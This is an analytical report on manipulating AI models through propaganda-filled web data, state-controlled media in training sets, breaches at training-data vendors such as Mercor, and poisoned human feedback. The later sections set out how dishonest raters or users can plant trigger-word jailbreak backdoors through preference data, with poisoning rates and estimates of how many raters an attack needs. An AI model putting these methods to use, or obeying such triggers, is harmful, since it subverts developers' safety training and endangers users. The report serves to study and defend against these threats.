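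The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, counted links to a wider group of sites when it questioned chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini about Ukraine. Almost one answer in five linked to a Russian state source, according to *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025). That figure doesn't measure how often the answers were false. A chatbot asked for the Kremlin's position might reasonably link to a Kremlin news agency, though it ought to tell the user who runs the agency.

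The newest test is from Demos, another British think tank. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that isn't part of the Pravda network. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Miller writes in *AI Manipulation* that they collected about 3,000 answers, which works out to four for each combination of claim, model and language.

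*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that in 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited the foundation in support of a story that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products. Another 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. The models rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52% of answers.

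OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model and had offered it only to software developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model tested from its finished product. These are fair objections to treating 16.6% as the risk to an ordinary user in mid-2026. But other companies build products on raw models, so the result still matters to people who use them.

Miller presents the Demos results as evidence of an attack on retrieval that doesn't change the model. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post about the study, objects that the researchers never ruled out that the models had learned the claims in training. Retrieval is the more likely explanation when an answer cites one of the foundation's articles, although models sometimes produce a link from memory. The test can't show whether a model retrieved a claim or learned it in training if the answer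 repeats it without a link. Asking each question once with web search on and once with it off would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The post's stronger objection is to Demos's evidence of intent. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers treated a setting in the foundation's web pages that lets search engines show previews of any length as a strong sign that its operators were targeting AI. A common website plugin adds the setting automatically. According to the post, the setting is also on Demos's own site and in the Euronews article about the study. It also appears in the trade magazine Insurance Journal's copy of Baker and Bengani's Bloomberg report.

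### How the questions produce the rates

| Test | Questions about | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims from Pravda | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, some widely debunked | Answers confirming the claim | 5% |
| ISD, via Desmarais, 2025 | The war in Ukraine | Answers linking to Russian state sources | Almost 20% |
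| Miller and colleagues, 2026 | 50 claims from one fake NGO | Answers endorsing, repeating or legitimising the claim | 16.6% |

These tests used different chatbots at different times, so the table can't show whether the problem is growing. The results vary partly because some questions were more obscure than others, and data from Alyukov's team can be used to see how much this mattered. The team asked three broad questions about well-known stories, five questions from NewsGuard's report, and five very specific ones modelled on stories that only Pravda sites carried. They collected 32 answers to each question.

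| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Very specific | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian missile? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

If the study had asked only broad questions, it would have reported that chatbots never cite Pravda. The rate would have been 12.5% with only very specific questions, and 35% (28 of 80) for Copilot alone with the broad questions excluded. The Copilot rate is close to NewsGuard's headline number, but NewsGuard counted repeated claims, while this rate counts links. Each rate would be accurate for the questions and chatbots it covers.

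A chatbot is also more likely to accept a false claim when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes the ban, than when asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that it had written prompts so that the chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question. Testing leading questions is reasonable because some users ask them, but the resulting rate doesn't apply to users in general. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links, which probably made chatbots less likely to agree outright and more likely to give links than in a normal conversation.

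The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Alyukov's team says NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules. The failure rate in the Demos test was 16.6%. It would rise to 47.5% if it included answers that didn't disclose the sanctions, and fall if it counted only answers that clearly endorsed a false claim.

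The Harvard study's 5% isn't a reliable estimate for all users either. The study used 13 questions, and a chatbot usually gave the same answer when asked a question again. For chatbots other than Gemini, repeated answers differed on whether to support a false claim only 3–4% of the time. The 416 answers therefore provide much less information than 416 independent answers would, and a different set of 13 questions could have changed the result considerably.

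### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results reflect data voids, topics on which few credible sources exist, rather than successful grooming. If Pravda had groomed the models, they reason, its sites should appear in answers to all sorts of questions, but they appeared only when a question closely matched a Pravda story that the mainstream press hadn't covered. A search engine has little else to return for such a question. A user receives propaganda only if they ask something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

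This is persuasive evidence that Pravda has not shifted chatbots' answers about the war in general. It is less persuasive as an alternative explanation to deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can create the void by inventing a story. Nobody has a reason to write that NATO generals didn't die in Sumy until a Russian outlet claims they did, so for a while the only pages on the subject are false. Most of the Demos claims were of this kind. A Lawfare article describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media and tune their pages for search engines, often mainly to reach AI models.

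Alyukov's team accepts that a campaign could target data voids, but doubts that Pravda does. The network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories the Western press has covered thoroughly, while a campaign aimed at voids would presumably concentrate on obscure topics. That seems right about how the network chooses its material. But a site that republishes everything will also fill any voids that exist, whether or not its owners chose them, so bulk publishing could be an effective, if inefficient, way to exploit them.

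How many people see the results depends on how often users ask these questions. Alyukov's team thinks ordinary users would rarely ask them, and calls on AI companies to release aggregate data on chatbot use, which would help settle this. A story that spreads on social media is a likely exception. Thousands of people might ask a chatbot about the Dubai flats within a day of seeing a post, before journalists can check the story. The void would close once fact-checks appeared, so the speed of reporting may matter more here than the number of propaganda pages.

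The two explanations also call for different remedies. A developer can block Pravda's domains from its search results, at least until new ones appear, but filling a void takes journalists willing to cover obscure claims. If the material has influenced a model's weights, the developer would need to filter the next training set or correct the model in post-training.

Language is the largest gap in these tests. Alyukov's team asked questions only in English, and Demos used English, French and German. Neither tested Armenian or Russian, the language in which operators had copied Wikipedia's pages about Armenia. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that English-language chatbots might be able to guard against Russian poisoning, but that companies may not have enough specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

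## Does state control of the press change what models say?

State control of the press probably changes what models say, although nobody outside the AI companies can measure by how much. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies that link government control of the press to friendlier answers about that government. Most of the evidence concerns China, and none of it involves hacking or fake websites.

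In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers argue that state-directed news is common in training data, that commercial models have learned some of it, that training on it makes a model's answers more favourable, and that commercial models show the pattern this would produce. They acknowledge that none of the studies could prove alone that state media control affects what models say.

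### State news in the training data

The first study measured how much of a typical training set is state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or directs, whichever outlet prints it. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences that also appear in articles scripted by China's Publicity Department or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app.

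About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total. That is about 41 times the rate for documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, almost a quarter matched.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a developer who blocked every official outlet would still collect most of the material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state media by web domain in FineWeb-2, another dataset built from Common Crawl, and found that they made up 0.2% of Chinese pages. Perhaps by coincidence, 12% of the 1.64% of documents that matched in the UC San Diego study is also about 0.2%. The two teams used different datasets and lists of outlets, but the comparison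 suggests that counting by domain misses most of the state's text.

The matching method has the opposite weakness, because it could also flag a blog post that quotes an official article to criticise it. The comparison with Wikipedia counts documents, but developers can give Wikipedia more weight by repeating it during training.

Commercial developers might have filtered this material out, so the second study tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers took 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 phrases from the general Chinese web, and gave each model the first half of each phrase. The models completed 3–10% of the state phrases, at least as often as the general ones. This is decent evidence that they had trained on such text, but it isn't conclusive. Official Chinese is full of stock phrases that a model might guess, and an ending could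 count as a match even if nearly 40% of its characters differed.

Newer models score higher, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's companion website. However, the researchers allowed the newer models longer answers and told them to continue the text without commentary, which may explain some of the increase.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed the training data themselves. They took Llama-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and further pretrained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general web text from CulturaX. They compared each copy's answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only instruction fine-tuning.

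When asked in Chinese, a model retrained on 6,400 documents of scripted news gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the documents had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. In one example, the original model called China an autocracy and the retrained one called it a democracy. A slight change of tone counts as much towards the 80% figure as a reversal like this one.

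The charts in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* show that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web text. Some of the 80% therefore comes from giving the model more Chinese text of any kind. The gap between scripted news and general web text is a better measure of what state scripting adds, though an imperfect one, because the web text comes from CulturaX, which also contains state-coordinated media.

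The experiment is a poor guide to how many documents a government would need. Llama 2 is an old model, and the researchers added the documents after Meta had finished pretraining it. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The researchers acknowledge that recently added documents are likely to have more influence. The experiment does establish that scripted news can shift a model's answers, which the first two studies couldn't establish.

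The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English, and it spread to other languages, especially Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share characters with the training text. If commercial models learned from the same kind of news, they should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, the researchers wrote 828 political questions about six countries and put them to commercial models in both languages. Nine people then compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each was originally in, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. The figure for questions about other countries was 52.8%, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, and did not differ significantly from chance.

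AI judges compared a larger set of answers. Fortune (2026) reports results of 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Opus judged Anthropic's, so both also graded their own answers. Reassuringly, the human and AI results for GPT-3.5 are close.

Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's government in nearly 75% of pairs of answers for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o.

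The last study covered 37 countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live in one country. For countries in the worst category of press freedom, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English 75% of the time, compared with 54% for countries in the best category. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to China, but the link with press freedom is only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press differ in other ways that could affect the result, such as how much independent writing exists in their language and how well a model handles that language.

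The original models were obsolete by the time the paper came out in May 2026, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, covers nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China in Chinese. The team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refusals may be most common on the most sensitive subjects, so the results for those two models are less complete.

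DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap between languages was small, at 59%, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models within each language, ranked it the most favourable to China in both. Comparing a model's answers across languages can therefore miss a slant that its developer has built into every language.

### What else could explain the gap?

Translation is the easiest alternative explanation to test. The AI judges read machine translations, which could have softened criticism, but in the newer tests they compared each pair once in English and once in Chinese. Bad translation also wouldn't explain why human raters found a large gap for China and almost none for other countries.

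Models may also be more positive in Chinese whatever the subject. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) found some evidence of this when four models wrote about 30 American and 30 Chinese political issues. The table uses the paper's published percentages to show how much the balance of answers (the share that were positive minus the share that were negative) changed when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English.

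| Model | Developer's country | Shift on US issues | Shift on China issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | US | +7.4 points | +35.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 | US | +4.9 points | +17.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −8.1 points | +41.2 points |
| Qwen3 | China | −10.3 points | +42.5 points |

The American models became more positive about US issues in Chinese, but the shift on Chinese issues was more than three times as large. A general tendency to be more positive in Chinese therefore explains only part of the gap. The comparison isn't perfect because some of the "US issues", such as American policy on Taiwan, also involve China.

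Culture is harder to rule out. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model trained on their writing would reflect that even if officials had scripted none of it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) offers limited evidence against a general cultural explanation, because all 20 models it covers answered surveys about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. But the surveys covered topics like divorce and corporal punishment, and a model could give American answers about divorce and still repeat Chinese views on the Communist Party. Public opinion also isn't independent of the press, since censorship affects both what people read and what they can safely post.

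*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a different explanation. It compares seven small base models with the chat versions their developers made from them. Bladon and Bent gave each model descriptions of invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked it to choose which country had acted more justifiably.

Six of the seven base models were close to neutral between countries in English. After post-training, the three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

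That finding matters a great deal for how favourable a model is to China overall, but Waight's team measured the difference between two languages. Bladon and Bent's results for base models partly support Waight's on that difference. Before any post-training, all seven models were slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. If language made no difference, the chance of all seven leaning that way would be about one in 128. Two of the seven results are unreliable, because Mistral's base model almost never picked either of the offered answers and the GLM base model may already have had some post-training. For the other five, the chance is one in 32. Post-training didn't reliably widen the gap between the languages.

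Both explanations are probably right. Post-training seems to set much of a model's overall attitude, while pretraining seems to make that attitude vary by language. A developer that did most of its post-training in English might also leave more of the slant from pretraining in the model's Chinese answers. Researchers would need a commercial chatbot's base model and training data to separate these effects, and the developers of closed models don't release them.

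China also regulates Chinese models directly by requiring developers to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes. The gap in American models is therefore better evidence for Waight's explanation, because Beijing doesn't regulate how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its chatbots.

None of these comparisons shows which answer is more accurate. They use English as the baseline, but English-language text has its own slants. flyingpenguin objects that the criteria Waight's team applies to Chinese state propaganda also fit American narratives in English sources. That is a good reason not to treat the English answer as neutral, but it doesn't explain why the gap is larger where the press is less free.

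### Influence without an attack

On this evidence, it would be wrong to call the result an attack, because data poisoning is deliberate and nobody has shown that China's press control was meant to affect AI. Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the paper, told UC San Diego that the results aren't evidence that governments control their media "with chatbots in mind". Chinese officials were directing newspapers long before chatbots existed, and influencing readers at home was an obvious reason to do so.

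But the same text could be part of an attack if an official ordered it so that models would learn from it. A million extra articles ordered for that purpose might look exactly like last year's, and a developer couldn't tell the difference by reading them. Proof of intent would have to come from outside the data, for example from leaked plans like those of the Kremlin contractor that wanted to "train" AI platforms. Waight's team expects governments to try this as chatbots become more important, if they aren't trying already.

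Whether a state intends to influence models matters more to governments than to developers. A government needs evidence of intent before it can justify sanctions or retaliation, but a developer that wants balanced answers can give state text less weight whatever its purpose. Replacing articles that were never written because of censorship would be harder.

The effect of the planted comments in Graf's experiment mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. A state press works on a larger scale, publishing millions of documents in a language on the same themes over many years. This may be why some of the slant persists in finished chatbots, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

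Any government that supplies a large share of a language's text could have the same influence. Li and colleagues found that state media make up 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. These pages don't all come from one government or from controlled outlets. They class only 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages as coming from controlled outlets, and that category includes US-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia. In Norwegian Nynorsk, 7.7% of pages come from state media, all of it editorially independent.

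The United States has more English-language state-media pages than any other country, with 15.7 million compared with Russia's 8.3 million. State media from all countries together make up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, so private publishers have far more influence on what models learn in English.

Independent publishers can increase state-controlled outlets' share of training data by blocking crawlers, even if their own sites remain free to read. Controlled outlets accounted for 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump after 2024 to this blocking, which cut the number of pages from independent outlets several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

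State media can also affect answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, state-media articles to consult on 251 disputed territories. The articles moved answers towards the publishing country's claims, and those written in English for foreign readers had the strongest effect. Compared with answering without retrieved articles, consulting state media reduced the models' agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 set-ups and increased it in two. A government that already runs an English-language news service could therefore influence answers about disputed territory without creating new websites.

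## How exposed are the firms that label and write training data?

Labelling vendors are a weak point for theft, because a single break-in can expose several AI developers' plans. In March 2026, criminals broke into Mercor, a US firm that supplies expert-written training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, after it installed free software that had been tampered with. The thieves are known to have copied data, but not to have altered it. There is less evidence on tampering with training data. In experiments, dishonest raters planted backdoors by corrupting between 0.5% and 5% of the feedback, depending on the training method.

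### What the vendors do and hold

Developers have already collected most of the public web and now pay people to write what it lacks. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* distinguishes two kinds of vendor. Labelbox and Scale AI's core business supply general labelled data, while expert-data firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing recruit specialists and turn their work into training material.

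Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at reviewing merger contracts. A vendor recruits lawyers, who follow the developer's instructions to write questions, reference answers and grading rules, such as two points for spotting a clause that lets the buyer withdraw from the deal. Software can then apply those rules to the model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

| What a vendor may hold | What a rival or a state could do with it |
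|---|---|
| Task instructions | Learn which skills a developer is working on |
| Grading rules | Score and train its own model |
| Expert answers | Give its own model examples to imitate |
| Workers' identity papers and interviews | Impersonate, recruit or blackmail them |

The grading rules may be more useful than the answers, because a developer can reuse the rules on every new attempt its model makes. Rankings of two answers from one model are probably less useful to an outsider, whose own model makes different mistakes.

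Rival developers use the same vendors because specialists are hard to find and no developer needs them all year. A developer might want forty radiologists for a month, after which the vendor can offer them work from another developer. The vendor Mercor, founded in 2023, has signed up nearly five million experts. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in six months of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

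Developers can switch to other vendors, such as Handshake or micro1, but that doesn't solve the problem if the new vendor also works for their rivals. A spy who gets into any shared vendor could compare what several leading developers are trying to improve.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The Mercor break-in began two suppliers away, with a widely used security scanner called Trivy. The developers of LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program send requests to many different AI services, used Trivy to check their code. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy and used it to get a LiteLLM maintainer's login. LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month, according to The Next Web. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also traces the attack to Trivy, but presents this as the company's belief rather than a settled finding.

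On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install software. The tampered code searched each computer it ran on for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

That was long enough because many systems install the newest version of a library automatically. A company could receive the bad version without choosing LiteLLM if another tool it used depended on the library. Customers running LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) were not affected, because the image specifies the exact version of each component.

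Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder may have had access for most of a week. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, relays a report that the intruder used a stolen login for Mercor's private network.

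The extortion group Lapsus$ announced the theft of Mercor's data on 30 March and began auctioning it. Security researchers think the group was working with TeamPCP. Mercor then confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it but did not immediately answer questions about Lapsus$'s claims (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, The Record).

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting. In early April, Google was reportedly assessing the breach, and Anthropic had not commented publicly about its own exposure.

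Later accounts of whether Meta still works with Mercor are hard to reconcile. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended all its work with Mercor. But Mercor (2026) said on 25 June, in its statement on the finished investigation, that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Perhaps Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta left after the statement. If Mercor is right about the other labs, the breach did little to reduce their dependence on the company.

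Workers began suing Mercor almost immediately. A Hawaii resident filed a class action on 1 April, alleging that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven such suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some allegations concern Mercor's ordinary business rather than the breach. Plaintiffs say it monitored contractors' computers, shared what it saw with clients, and trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor calls the claims speculative and strongly disputes them.

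### What Mercor confirmed and what the thieves claimed

| Subject | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by others |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | The intruder downloaded data, amount not given | About 4 terabytes (Lapsus$) |
| Workers | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of experts | 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of interviews and identity documents (Lapsus$); over 40,000 people affected (lawsuit) |
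| Software | Nothing published | 939 GB of source code (Lapsus$) |
| Customers | "Very limited" impact | Some customers' datasets and project details exposed (unconfirmed reports) |

The figures for workers could both be true. A group of 40,000 people is large, but it is only 0.8% of five million, so it could still be a limited share of Mercor's experts.

Lapsus$'s list also doesn't show that the group had any training data. The three items add up to the whole claimed theft of 4.15 terabytes (939 GB + 211 GB + 3,000 GB), and none is described as customers' data. Training data could still be in the database or among the source code, because text takes up very little space. A million expert answers of 1,000 words each would need only about 6 GB. The size of the theft is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI developers lost.

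Fortune (2026) described the reports about customers' datasets as unconfirmed, and Kannegieter, writing soon after the breach, said nobody outside Mercor knew how much annotated data had leaked. Mercor says the impact was limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms, so their material isn't on Mercor's systems. That is plausible, but the lawsuits allege that the stolen data included screenshots of workers' computers. If Mercor took screenshots while people worked, some could show a customer's instructions and questions even though the customer hosted them.

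Mercor hired outside investigators, including Google's security firm Mandiant, and says it gave each customer the findings relevant to that customer. The public has only Mercor's summary of the findings, and Mercor has an interest in reassuring customers and limiting its legal liability.

### Could a state buy or repeat the theft?

Kannegieter argues that Chinese developers will surely try to get the data stolen from Mercor, and any that later thefts put up for sale. Lapsus$ allegedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising to sell it to only one buyer. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, which is more than $1.5 million. Kannegieter also cites American accusations of covert distillation as evidence that Chinese firms will take risks to catch up. He reasons that if a rival can copy both a model's answers and its expert data, computing power becomes a more important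 advantage for the United States.

The price comparison holds only if the archive contains much of the contractors' work. If it is mostly recorded job interviews, $1 million is a bad deal for an AI developer. An intelligence service might still want the archive, because a list of the specialists who train American models, with their passports and recorded interviews, would be useful for recruiting or blackmailing them.

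Distillation is also weaker evidence than Kannegieter suggests. The accused firms allegedly broke Anthropic's rules to get answers from a service open to customers, whereas buying from extortionists means knowingly buying stolen data. A company with foreign investors or customers might be reluctant to do that. An intelligence service would have less to fear from a lawsuit, and it could buy the archive through a middleman and pass the useful parts to domestic developers. China also has its own expert-data firms, as Kannegieter notes, so stolen material would save its developers time and money rather than give them something they couldn't otherwise obtain.

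Lapsus$ had to advertise the stolen data to get paid, which prompted Mercor's customers to start investigating. A state that carried out the theft itself could keep it secret, and its spy agency could read new task instructions for months and learn how a developer's priorities were changing. Kannegieter mentions that more sophisticated hackers might also be trying to get into Mercor, but he calls this speculation, and none of the public findings about the breach involves a state.

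The method has worked more than once. After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments, stricter checks and digital signatures on its container images. LiteLLM (2026) has acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 this new process built, signed and published a malicious version. A signature shows that a release came from the official pipeline, so it offers little protection when an attacker controls that pipeline.

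The October version was on PyPI for 104 minutes. Container images, which had been safe in March, contained it for 154 minutes, according to the times in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). LiteLLM first reported that the attacker used three engineers' accounts, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and a third to delete the records. This would have defeated a rule requiring two people to approve each release. LiteLLM later warned that parts of its early report were wrong or incomplete, so these details may have changed.

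Both attacks spread widely without singling out AI training, so criminals may have reached Mercor largely by luck. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. A domain's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone got into the company's systems. But a state with the same data could search it specifically for labelling vendors.

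### How a rater could bias a model

Sabotaging a vendor's data is harder than stealing it, because a saboteur has to change the data and get the change past the vendor's and developer's checks. One way to do this is through the ratings used in preference tuning.

In one common method, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer:

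Chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A dishonest rater who keeps choosing wrong answers raises their scores, and the chatbot may learn to imitate those answers.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr tested how many dishonest choices a rater would have to make to plant a backdoor in a chatbot. Their hypothetical attacker could write requests as well as judge the answers. He added a trigger word to harmful requests and marked the harmful answer as the better one, so that the chatbot would normally refuse harmful requests but comply with any that contained the trigger.

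The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced its accuracy at picking out the harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The chatbot was harder to corrupt, and in models of up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived the full training process only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons. The rater can influence the scores but can't write the chatbot's answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

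Newer training methods may have removed some of this protection. DPO, the form of preference tuning used in several of the pretraining experiments, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Pathmanathan and colleagues, found that planting a backdoor required poisoning at least 4% of the data with the older method but as little as 0.5% with DPO.

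A saboteur may not need a job as a rater. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues showed that a single user could teach a model false facts or insecure coding habits through upvotes and downvotes, if the developer later trained on that feedback. The user asked the model to produce either a normal answer or a poisoned one at random, then rewarded the poisoned one. This was a laboratory demonstration, and a developer can prevent the attack by not training on raw user votes or by limiting how much feedback it uses from any one account.

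### How many raters would it take?

A state that wants to corrupt 5% of a project's ratings has to control the people who produce them. If 200 raters split the work equally and no one double-checks it, ten of them could corrupt 5% of the ratings by corrupting everything they were given, and one could corrupt 0.5%.

If two randomly chosen raters judge each comparison and a trusted supervisor settles any disagreement, a corrupt choice gets through only when both raters are corrupt. This happens in roughly p² of comparisons, where p is the share of raters who are corrupt.

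| Share of ratings to corrupt | Corrupt raters needed, no second check | Corrupt raters needed, two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 of 200 | About 15 of 200 |
| 5% | 10 of 200 | About 45 of 200 |

The 200 raters are a made-up figure, but the pattern would hold for a project of any size. A second opinion makes the attack much harder, and each disagreement gives the supervisor a chance to notice it. A second opinion offers less protection if the corrupt raters can choose their tasks, or if the second rater sees the first one's choice and tends to approve it.

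Percentages may also be the wrong measure, because in Souly's fine-tuning experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. If human feedback works the same way, a large project would be no safer than a small one against a rater who can produce a few hundred bad examples. Rando and Tramèr's study wasn't designed to settle this.

Expert-data projects differ from this example in two ways that probably help a saboteur. The experts often write the questions and answers themselves, so one of them could introduce a trigger without having to find it in somebody else's text. And few people are qualified to check the work. A vendor can easily find a second person to judge which of two emails is more polite, but it may have only three specialists in a rare heart condition.

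Narrow political subjects can also depend on very few people. A hundred raters might see questions about China's economy, while one regional specialist might write all the questions about a disputed island. She could slant the answers without a backdoor trigger, and a reviewer who knew less than she did might mistake the slant for expertise. Bladon and Bent found that post-training can turn a fairly neutral model for or against China, but this doesn't show that one contractor could do it, because developers set the instructions and combine work from many people.

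### Bribed workers and false names

In *Poison the Well*, a 2023 paper for Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, Falk and Brown argue that low pay makes data labellers vulnerable to bribes from foreign governments, which could also put pressure on them through corrupt local officials. They describe how technology companies send labelling work to countries including Kenya, Uganda, the Philippines and Venezuela. OpenAI, for example, used an outsourcing firm whose Kenyan workers earned about $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text.

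They said there was no evidence that anyone had done this yet. Their case for state involvement is circumstantial, resting on China's and Russia's interests in African and South American countries and on the level of corruption in the four labelling countries. They also cite the finding that an attacker needs to poison only 0.01% of the data, but that figure comes from Carlini's work on image datasets collected from the web, so it is a poor guide to how many human ratings an attacker would have to change.

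The labelling workforce has partly changed since then, and now includes professionals such as radiologists and corporate lawyers, who are harder to bribe with a small payment than someone earning $2 an hour. But a state could afford to bribe any of them, so money was probably never its main obstacle. It would find it harder to recruit enough people on the right project without one of them reporting the approach. That would be easier where one expert writes all the answers on a narrow subject, because the state would need only one recruit.

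A government can also put its own workers into foreign companies under false names. North Korea has done this on a large scale, mainly to earn money. In June 2025, the US Justice Department said that North Korean technology workers had used stolen or fake identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the workers' company laptops in their homes so that the workers appeared to be logging in from there.

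Prosecutors said that someone in the scheme had opened files at one of the victims, a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and had taken technical data covered by US export controls. This is a documented case of false-identity workers reaching a company that builds AI, but prosecutors did not accuse anyone of altering training data, and the company was not a labelling vendor.

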